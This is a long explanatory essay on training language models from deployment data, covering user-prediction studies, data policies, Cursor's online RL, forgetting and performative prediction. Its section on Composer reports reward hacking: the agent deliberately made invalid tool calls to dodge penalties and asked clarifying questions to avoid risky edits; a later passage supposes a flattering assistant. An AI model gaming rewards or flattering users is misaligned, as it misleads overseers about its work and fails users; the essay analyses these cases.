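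Unlike those two methods, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains the assistant to predict what the user will write. The paper is the closest test of whether such training improves assistance. Its assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft. Before showing a draft, the assistant privately predicts the user's reply and revises the draft if that reply sounds dissatisfied.

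Training combines a prediction loss on the user's reply to each draft with RL on task success. The user sees only the last draft, but training also needs replies to the discarded ones. The researchers can ask the user for these afterwards because Qwen3-32B plays the user, so every reply in the experiment is simulated, including those the paper calls actual replies.

They trained versions with and without the prediction loss, using the same prompts and drafting procedure. They also tried each with and without a small penalty for taking up the user's time.

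| Training | Maths problems solved, % | Code tests passed, % | Writing, overlap with a reference document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 |
| Task reward + prediction | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
| Task reward + time penalty | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Task reward + time penalty + prediction | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

Prediction helped in all six comparisons, but only two of the gains, taken separately, are more than twice their uncertainty based on the reported standard errors. The comparisons should be somewhat more precise than this suggests, because the versions faced the same tasks. With the time penalty in place, prediction also cut the number of user replies by 8% on coding and 17% on writing, but made almost no difference on maths.

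The assistant learned to predict users' replies. Word overlap between predicted and observed replies was 43.8 with the prediction loss and 12.8 without it on coding, 35.8 and 15.8 on writing, and 19.7 and 14.0 on maths. As in ECHO, training on reward alone taught the model little about the responses it would receive.

These results may not carry over to people. A language model's replies are more regular than a person's, so the result on coding would probably be worse than 43.8 with human users. The simulated user also based its feedback on reference information about each task, so learning to predict its complaints partly means learning to spot wrong answers. Someone who asks for help with a maths problem usually can't tell which step is wrong, so their replies would teach the assistant less. Zeng and colleagues name a study with human users as the most important next step.

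The best evidence from real people comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict real users' messages in WildChat, much as UserLM does. This model then played the user while a separate 3B assistant learned by RL from judges' scores of whole conversations. As a control, an identical assistant was trained with the same 14B model playing the user, but that model had only been instructed to do so, not trained to predict users' messages.

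In one study, 283 participants compared the assistants side by side over at least five turns of a writing task. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the trained user model to the original assistant 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and to the control 57.3% of the time. The control did no better than the original, with participants preferring it 50.6% of the time.

Only the practice partner differed, so learning from real users' messages must have caused the improvement. The improvement may not have come from users' replies, though, because the trained partner had also learned how real users open a conversation, while the control's partner invented its own openings. Suh and colleagues also tested an assistant whose instructed partner started from real openings, using WildBench, a benchmark in which language models score responses to real user requests. The assistant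 with the trained partner still won 60.0% of comparisons, so realistic later messages probably help too.

Larger trained partners predicted users better and produced better assistants. On WildBench, the assistant's win rate over the original was 67.9% with a 7B partner, 68.4% with a 14B partner and 75.0% with a 32B partner. Larger partners that were given only instructions brought no significant gain. The assistant improved in areas such as clarity and detail, but its numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly.

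None of these studies shows that an assistant improves just by learning to predict real users' replies. Suh and colleagues used real messages and real judges but did not train their assistant with a prediction loss. Zeng and colleagues did use that loss, but their assistant received no replies from people.

The 50,000 exchanges that Kleine Buening and colleagues used would be enough for a first test. A developer could train one assistant to predict the real replies and another to predict the same replies shuffled between conversations, give both the same RL, and then have people choose between them. If people truly preferred one assistant 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it. This would test the choice of prediction target on old logs, but testing online learning would also require people to reply to the assistant's own latest answers.

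## Training on a live product's traffic

Only a company with a popular product can collect large numbers of human replies to its model's latest answers. How much it can learn from them depends on the volume of usable text, what users and the law permit, and how quickly it can update the model's weights using new replies.

### How much traffic there is

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Assuming each user types 1,000 tokens a week, they would produce about 62 trillion tokens a year. That is nearly five times the 13 trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain and mid-train its Code World Model.

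Published message counts allow a partial check of the figure of 1,000 tokens per user per week. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied a large sample of consumer conversations, and United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that more than 700 million weekly users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. That is about 25 messages per user per week, so 1,000 tokens would mean 40 tokens, or roughly 30 English words, per message. This seems plausible for a typed question but too low for a message with a pasted document.

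At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 1.6 trillion messages a year. That would be 31 trillion tokens at an average of 20 tokens per message, or 156 trillion at an average of 100. The rate may be out of date, because PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that weekly message volume grew by more than 500% in the year to July 2025.

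Some of this text, such as the opening message of each conversation, can only serve as input and doesn't count as an observation. If conversations averaged four user messages and a fifth of users opted out of training (both invented figures), the 62 trillion tokens would shrink to about 37 trillion.

Much of the rest is about similar topics. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while programming had a relatively small share. The figure doesn't measure duplication, because these topics are broad and two requests for help with writing may have almost no text in common.

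Some repetition is also useful, because a model needs many similar cases to learn how often people react in a given way. If users complain about 40% of wordy answers, a model can estimate that rate from 1,000 independent cases with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and from a million cases with an error of 0.05 points. Further cases add little to that estimate, though they may help with rarer requests and less typical users.

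Agents could supply far more text per user. *Codex 301 Advanced Features and Automations*, a set of training slides on OpenAI's coding agent, describes a 25-hour run that used 13 million tokens and produced 45,000 lines of code. At the assumed typing rate, 250 people would need a year to type that many tokens. The token count doesn't separate tool output from the model's own writing, and it may include the same text again each time the model rereads it. If half the tokens were new tool output, about 10 million such runs would match the 62 trillion typed tokens. Tool output is also repetitive, which is why Alibaba's Qwen team excluded 90% of boilerplate replies from its training loss.

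### What the companies may use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train on some consumer traffic and exclude most business traffic unless the customer agrees. Their main consumer terms appear in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) covers developers who reach its models through an API, the interface for calling a model from other software. For a few entries, the table relies on outside trackers: ConductAtlas, which quotes OpenAI's retention clause, and BAA Atlas, in *Does Google Gemini train on your data?*, and *Does Claude train on your data?*

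| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on |
| Retention of consumer chats | No fixed period in the training notice | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to three years after human review |
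| Business plans | No training by default | No training, according to BAA Atlas | No training of models outside the customer's domain, according to BAA Atlas |
| API | No training by default; retention for up to 30 days, according to ConductAtlas | No training and seven days' retention, according to BAA Atlas | No training on paid use; training on free use, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
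| What agents see | Separate Codex setting for "full environments" | Includes data from Claude for Chrome; excludes raw content from connectors and MCP servers | Includes screenshots from phone automation while Keep Activity is on |

Defaults probably determine how much consumer traffic a company can use. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic presented its 2025 change as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The companies' notices give no opt-out rates, so the one-fifth assumed above could be much too high or too low.

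OpenAI and Google both make an exception to training opt-outs when a user gives feedback. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback, including any uploads and data from connected apps. The only conversations available from these users are therefore ones that prompted feedback, so an observation-prediction model trained on them would overestimate how often such users react strongly. Temporary chats at OpenAI and Google, and incognito chats at Anthropic, are not used for ordinary training.

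The exclusions for agents matter more. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that training data can include whole chats and coding sessions, but not raw content from connectors such as Google Drive or from MCP servers, unless someone copies it into the conversation. Suppose Claude reads a contract through a connector and then advises the user to delay signing. The record may keep the advice and the user's reply but omit the contract. A model trained on that record can't learn to predict what the connector returned, and part of the reason for the advice is missing. The privacy rule is sensible, but it can reintroduce confounding that an agent's complete logs avoid.

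Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also explains that the company removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using it, and filters or obscures sensitive data. If a user complains about yesterday's advice in a new chat, a developer with only the unlinked records would struggle to match the complaint to the original chat.

European data protection law limits what companies can do with user data even when their own terms allow more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for each purpose they use personal data for, to collect only what that purpose needs, and to keep the data no longer than necessary. The rules are stricter for data about health, religion and some other subjects, all of which people discuss with chatbots.

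Google's legal basis for training on ordinary Gemini chats is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its own need against the effect on the people concerned. It relies on consent to train on voice recordings and on video from Gemini Live, its spoken mode. Users in the EU may have a right to object. Agents make the balance harder to judge because they read other people's data. A person whose email an agent opens has not accepted the agent's terms and may not know the agent exists.

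Business traffic raises a different legal problem. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. Anthropic names its commercial customers as the controllers of their data, and Google's terms treat paid API prompts similarly. Such a company needs the customer's agreement to reuse the customer's records for its own training, and the customer needs a lawful reason to give it. Much of the richest interaction data, which comes from agents working inside companies, may therefore be the hardest to obtain.

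Quick training also gives users less time to withdraw their data. OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations, and Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat for future training, but neither policy removes what a model has already learned. A user might delete a chat before the developer trains on it if a new model comes out every few months, but this is much less likely if a new version comes out every few hours. Deletion and retention limits also restrict which old records a developer can replay to prevent forgetting.

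### Cursor's loop

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, has described how it trains two of its models on live traffic. One is Tab, which suggests the user's next edit. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, producing more than 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

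Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer unwanted suggestions. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

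Training follows the policy gradient. For a situation $s$, an action $a$ and a reward $R$, it estimates

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\big].$$

The average is over actions from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. After an update, the old suggestions come from a slightly different policy, so Cursor releases the new policy and collects new reactions to it. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Developers can reweight older data to correct for the difference, but the estimate becomes noisier as the difference between the two policies grows.

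The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. For the same amount of typing, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismiss fewer. If the old acceptance rate were 30%, a hypothetical figure, dismissals would have fallen by about 30%.

RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful use of online RL to improve a production service. That may be true of code assistants built on language models, but recommendation systems had already been learning from clicks for years.

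Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to calculate a change to all the model's weights.
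4. It tests the new version for regressions on a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users and starts again.

At two billion tokens per cycle, the lowest figure consistent with "billions", continuous operation would process about 3.5 trillion tokens a year, including Composer's own output. Cursor needs large batches because user behaviour is a noisy signal. For example, a programmer may delete a good edit after changing plans, or keep a bad one without reading it.

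Cursor ran an A/B test in which some users got the trained Composer 1.5 and others got the earlier version. With the trained version, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error, and they don't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. The first two measures resemble the behaviour that Cursor rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better programming than an independent test would be.

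Both loops use RL on user behaviour, and neither post describes a loss for predicting observations. In Jain's example, a rejected suggestion gets a reward of −0.25, whatever the programmer types instead. Composer may use the log from a failing test to make its next edit, but the training that Jackson and colleagues describe doesn't include predicting the log.

Tab's actions are its guesses about what the programmer will do next, and the observation is the programmer's response to them, so Tab is not a counterexample. Cursor considered a model that predicts this response. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had used a small statistical model with 11 inputs to score each situation, and it suppressed suggestions when the score fell below 15%. Cursor's best guess was that the score estimated the chance that the programmer would accept a suggestion. Cursor chose the policy gradient instead and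 left Tab to form any such estimate internally. Reward alone improved prediction little in the ECHO experiments, so any estimate Tab forms may be no more accurate than the 25% threshold requires.

The case for updating every few hours is also weaker for observation prediction, because complete old logs remain usable while the environment stays the same. Jackson and colleagues do give one reason to prefer live traffic whatever the loss. They find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, so training on real users removes the largest source of error in their simulations. Live feedback will take longer to arrive as agents take on longer tasks. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent working in the background may wait several hours. Terminal output arrives as soon as each command finishes, so a loss on that output would avoid this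 delay.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

This can happen even though discarded examples add nothing to the update. Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. Valid attempts then have an average reward of −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Some of the probability they lose shifts to broken calls, which carry no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Shrivastava and colleagues also dropped rollouts with invalid calls when they trained ECHO without a verifier, but those runs used no reward, so there was no penalty to avoid.

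Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward eventually made editing the better choice. In Jain's example for Tab, showing nothing also earns zero, but a suggestion with a good chance of acceptance earns more. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues write that editing would otherwise have fallen "precipitously", but they don't describe the new formula.

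They argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch, because real users complain where a simulator would record a high score. That seems right for faults users can see, such as an assistant that keeps asking questions. But a programmer may accept an edit with a security flaw and never connect it with a failure months later. The argument also assumes that someone is tracking the right metric. Cursor found the drop in editing because it tracked how often Composer edited.

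Cursor now belongs to a company that trains its own frontier models. Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reported the agreement in June, and Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the purchase took effect on 14 August. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, gained a large supply of programmers' interactions, and Cursor gained access to SpaceX's computing power. They had already released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. Neither article reports whether they trained it on Cursor's user data.

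### What the large laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI says ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. Anthropic expects such data to help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. In one part of Google's process, human reviewers assess a subset of chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve later answers. This trains the model on improved actions, which is closer to distilling feedback than to predicting what users say.

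None of these notices specifies which tokens the companies train on, or with what loss, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google already trains models to predict users' replies or tool output from deployment. Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba have disclosed losses on observations in their experiments, but their agents worked in research environments and not for customers.

A company could also do a slow version of observation prediction, without building anything like Cursor's loop, by adding permitted conversations to its next pretraining corpus. The ordinary next-token loss would then cover users' replies to its earlier model. It would also train the new model to copy the earlier model's answers, unless the company masked them. The consumer terms appear to allow such training, but they don't show whether any company does it.

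OpenAI's separate Codex setting for training on "full environments" comes closer than any other disclosure to covering tool observations. It indicates that OpenAI values more than the conversation text, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI trains models to predict what those environments return. A company could just as well use a copy of a real project to run RL with tests as the reward.

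## Changing the weights repeatedly without losing earlier knowledge

A developer who updates a deployed model every few hours, as Cursor does, trains mainly on data that arrived since the last update. The model can then lose skills that data didn't require, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid training mainly on recent data by mixing new conversations into the next pretraining corpus instead.

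Forgetting happens because a network's skills share the same weights. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on the new batch. This lowers the loss on that batch but takes no account of what else those weights do. Write $L_{\text{old}}$ for the loss on earlier data, $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives and $\Delta$ for the total change in the weights. If earlier training left $L_{\text{old}}$ near a minimum, its slope there is close to zero, and

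$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta.$$

The damage to earlier knowledge grows with the square of the distance the weights move. A hundred equal steps in unrelated directions move the weights about 10 step-lengths from where they started. A hundred steps in the same direction move them 100 step-lengths and do about 100 times as much damage, if the curvature of the loss is similar.

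Weight updates during deployment tend to push in the same direction for long stretches. An agent may spend an hour in one repository, or thousands of users may paste the same error after a popular library changes. In shuffled pretraining, other kinds of data keep appearing and pull the weights back. In a deployment stream, the mix of requests keeps changing, and old examples don't return unless the developer replays them.

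In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

### Twenty facts in sequence

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on facts. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One fact concerned Zorvathine, a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could use the facts as well as recite them, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

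| Update rule | Correct answers about the first 19 facts, after the 20th |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote in advance | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers, two versions | 27% and 31% |
| Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples per fact | 46% |

In the distillation runs, the teacher was the current model with the fact in its prompt. The best rule still did much worse than supplying the fact in the prompt. After all twenty updates, the model correctly answered about 46% of questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, compared with 77% when the relevant fact was in its prompt.

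Whether the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. In a separate experiment, they taught one fact and then ten more. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% when they taught the later ones through repeated statements and 44% to 48% when they used varied examples, regardless of how they had taught the first. Forgotten facts were not fully erased. Even when the model could no longer use a fact at all, the log-probability it assigned to the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the gain from the original training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact.

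The twenty updates also damaged general ability. Even with varied examples, the average score on a small set of maths, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%. The test conditions were harsh, because most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew and no update included earlier facts or ordinary text. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't control the size of the updates, so varied examples may help partly by changing the weights less.

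### Replay and self-distillation

Developers usually try to reduce forgetting with replay, mixing old data into each update. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks, one after another. The agent that learned from a buffer of past attempts kept its skills as long as the buffer still held enough samples from the old tasks.

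A language model can do this without a store, because it can generate text that resembles its own training data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each update, sampled text from it, and trained on

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

In the most effective version, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's on the replay text. Self-generated replay eliminated forgetting in the four-task experiment. With the KL penalty, it almost eliminated forgetting when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned Verilog, a language for designing circuits. Replaying another developer's pretraining data with plain next-token training caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn that data.

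Most of these experiments paired every batch of new data with a batch of replay, which roughly doubles the text to process but lets the developer use a higher learning rate and finish in fewer steps. Self-generated replay could also help where privacy rules stop a company from keeping old chats, although a model can reproduce text it memorised from a chat the user later deleted.

Replay doesn't increase how much the weights can store. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Meta's Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or about 400 tokens per parameter. Small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap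 to run probably have the least room for further learning.

Self-distillation instead trains a model on targets close to what it would already write. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a model given a worked example to teach the same model without the example. The student trains on answers it writes itself. On a test of tool use, the example raised the model's success from 42% to 100%. The teacher's answers were 0.68 nats from the original model's behaviour, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. Trained by self-distillation, one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn without losing the earlier skills, whereas a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill when training on the next began.

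Three skills is a short sequence, and training on a model's own outputs doesn't always prevent forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that standard RL caused severe forgetting over a sequence of tasks combining images and reasoning. RL often includes a KL penalty too, but computes it on the current task's data, so it doesn't measure changes in behaviour on earlier tasks.

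Online observation prediction gets little of self-distillation's protection against forgetting. Its rollouts are on-policy, but the tokens the model learns to predict come from a terminal or a person. *MixSD* (2026) proposes that forgetting comes from training on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If so, user replies should cause more forgetting than terminal logs, because they are much harder to predict. Nobody has tested this on interaction data, but it is a reason to use more replay when training on conversations.

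### Choosing an update schedule

The available schedules differ in how soon the model benefits from new experience and in what the developer has to pay or risk.

| Schedule | Learning takes effect | Main cost | Exposure to forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the weights after every session | Next session | Training and checks for each session | High, since each update rests on a few similar examples |
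| Update in batches every few hours | Same day | Replay, testing and release of each version | Moderate, and it can accumulate |
| Continue pretraining on new and old data mixed | Weeks or months | Large training runs | Low if the mix is broad |
| Train a small adapter for each user | Hours | Storing and loading many adapters; users don't share what the model learns | Confined to the adapter |
| Freeze the weights and write notes | Next session | Retrieval and space in the context | None in the weights, but notes can conflict or go unread |

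*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining after every session "prohibitively expensive". Google's Titans design, as described in *Transformer*, avoids full retraining by updating only a small memory module when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen.

Replay adds less compute to continued pretraining. If earlier data makes up 30% of the mix, as Meta found necessary for Code World Model, the developer trains on about 1.43 tokens in total for each new token.

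An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as the matrix itself. The developer can restore the original model by removing the adapter, which makes it easier to honour a deletion request. But LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting while the adapter is in use. Most of O'Neill and colleagues' runs used LoRA, and in one of Marek and colleagues' comparisons, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

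### Learning from deployment in rounds

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) combines notes with weight updates. A model plays a game without being given the rules, then reads 15 to 50 transcripts of its play and writes notes on the apparent rules and useful strategies. The researchers then train the model, without the notes, to act like a frozen copy that has them in its prompt. The developer deploys the updated model, collects new transcripts and repeats the process. Training needs only the transcripts, not a reward or access to the user's environment.

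The table gives pass rates for the first round. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid with holes in it. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target.

| Game and model | Before | Notes in the prompt | Notes trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

The first round gained 23.8 points on Frozen Lake and 13.9 on Sokoban. In Dong and colleagues' plots, scores continue to rise in later rounds. On Frozen Lake, the second round helped at all three model sizes they tried. When they replaced the summary notes with raw transcripts, the model scored only 7.8% on Sokoban after training, so it needed the notes to learn from its experience this way.

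The 1.7B model kept almost all of its original ability to follow instructions, while distilling teacher-written answers caused a clear decline. That check covered two rounds of 20 training steps each, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a year of updates.

The method trains the model on improved actions and has no loss on observations. Its notes can also be wrong. In Sokoban, X marks the box and O marks the target, but in the published examples of notes, X is described as an obstacle and the advice is to walk to O. Distillation trains mistakes like this into the weights along with the useful advice. A loss on predicting the next board would have helped correct this mistake, because X moves on the real board when the player pushes it.

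### Notes compared with weight updates

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, test both kinds of learning on the same stream of abstract grid puzzles. The stream contains 25 types of puzzle, each of which returns with new inputs after gaps, for 200 puzzles in all. The learner pays for every wrong answer and every worked example it requests. Afterwards the researchers freeze it and measure how much of this cost it saves, compared with the same learner without its memory, on familiar and unfamiliar types. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were:

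| What the learner kept | Saving on familiar types | Saving on new types |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| A stronger model's notes, with expert guidance | 34% | −5% |
| The worked examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each type | 65% | 3% |
| Weight updates, one user | 57% | 29% |
| Weight updates, two users | 55% | 40% |
| Weight updates, four users | 51% | 39% |

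Stored programs did best on familiar puzzles, but only weight updates helped measurably with new ones. Learning from two users, each with their own types of puzzle, helped more than learning from one, but adding two more users brought no further gain on new types. Lenton and colleagues didn't study what might leak from one user to another, which would matter if users brought private documents instead of puzzles.

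The weight-based learner imitated the reasoning of GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, on some 21,000 moves. Part of its gain came from learning to use the agent software at all. Each update also trained it on every game so far. The result shows that updating the weights with full replay can produce skills that transfer, but it doesn't test learning from a stream that never repeats. An attempt at self-distillation failed because the student often mistook the teacher's suggested move, shown in the tool's output, for a move it had already made.

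With one user, 152 of the 177 training rounds left the adapter unchanged because no new version did better on held-out games. Training and the teacher's labels cost about $1,250, or roughly $6 per puzzle. With four users, nearly a third of the later rounds still improved the adapter. The best interval between updates therefore depends on how quickly new kinds of experience arrive, and products with many users benefit more from frequent updates.

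Notes work better when the model lacks a rule that can be written down. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested frozen models on 97 simulated banking requests, each attempted four times. After an attempt, the agent wrote a rule to a shared memory. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with no memory. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it saw the correct actions after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% when it saw the correct actions.

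The notes also worked across models, whereas weight changes generally don't transfer between models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet reached 31.4% with Mistral's. But the study used the same requests each time, so it shows little about new kinds of request. The researchers were also testing their own company's memory system.

Agents that keep what they learn in written memory can also forget it. Chen and colleagues gave a frozen Gemini 3.6 Flash tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing details, then tasks that penalised needless questions. A method that rewrites the system prompt raised the model's score on the first kind by 15.5 points, but the model lost 13 of those points during the second. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), agents that rewrote their own instructions and tools for one software benchmark became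 almost unable to solve another they had adapted to earlier. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that keeping earlier experience in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems.

### Whether forgetting blocks online observation prediction

Forgetting probably limits how often a developer can update the model and makes updates more expensive, but doesn't rule out the method. Observation prediction suits replay unusually well because complete old logs stay usable as long as the environment stays the same. A developer can mix last year's terminal output with today's, which turns much of the stream back into shuffled data.

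Replay causes problems when the old data is out of date. Suppose a restart used to work on 86% of a fleet's machines and now works on 77%. A model trained on equal amounts of old and new logs would predict a success rate of about 82%, unless the logs include dates or other signs of the change. For facts that change often, an editable note is likely to work better than another weight update.

Small losses are harder to manage because they can accumulate. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. If each update removed 0.1% of a skill and nothing restored it, only 17% would be left after a year. A test of 1,000 tasks, half of them solved, has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to detect the loss from one update. Developers should therefore compare each version with a fixed earlier release as well as with the version before it.

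They can also retrain that release every few months on all the interaction data they are still allowed to keep, shuffled with older text. This prevents forgetting from building up over more than one period, and notes can cover urgent corrections in between. The main uncertainty is how long each period can safely be. The experiments here cover twenty facts, a few skills or a few hundred puzzles, and none measures forgetting over hundreds of updates that train a model to predict observations.

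## When the model influences what it has to predict

Replaying old logs works as long as the environment stays the same, but a deployed model can change its environment. If an assistant praises every business plan, users with doubts may stop asking it, and last year's conversations become a poor guide to this year's. The next batch of training data then depends partly on how the current version answers.

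### Stable predictions and good ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts can make the predicted outcome less likely, because drivers crowd onto roads that were forecast to be clear.

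The theory replaces the fixed dataset with a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the data that result from deploying a model with weights $\theta$. In causal terms, this is the interventional distribution under $do(\theta)$. The loss the model incurs once deployed is its performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The weights appear twice, so there are two ways to lower the loss. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls them learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data to make them easier to predict.

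Ordinary retraining only does the first. It fits a model to the data its predecessor produced, deploys it and repeats. If this process settles, it does so at a performatively stable point, a model that is the best fit to the data it produces itself:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable point need not have the lowest loss. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts a coin toss whose odds depend on the forecast. Suppose heads comes up 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the true chance. A forecast of 75% is stable because heads then comes up 75% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 83% is too high, since heads then comes up only 77% of the time, but its error is slightly lower, at 0.183,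 because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

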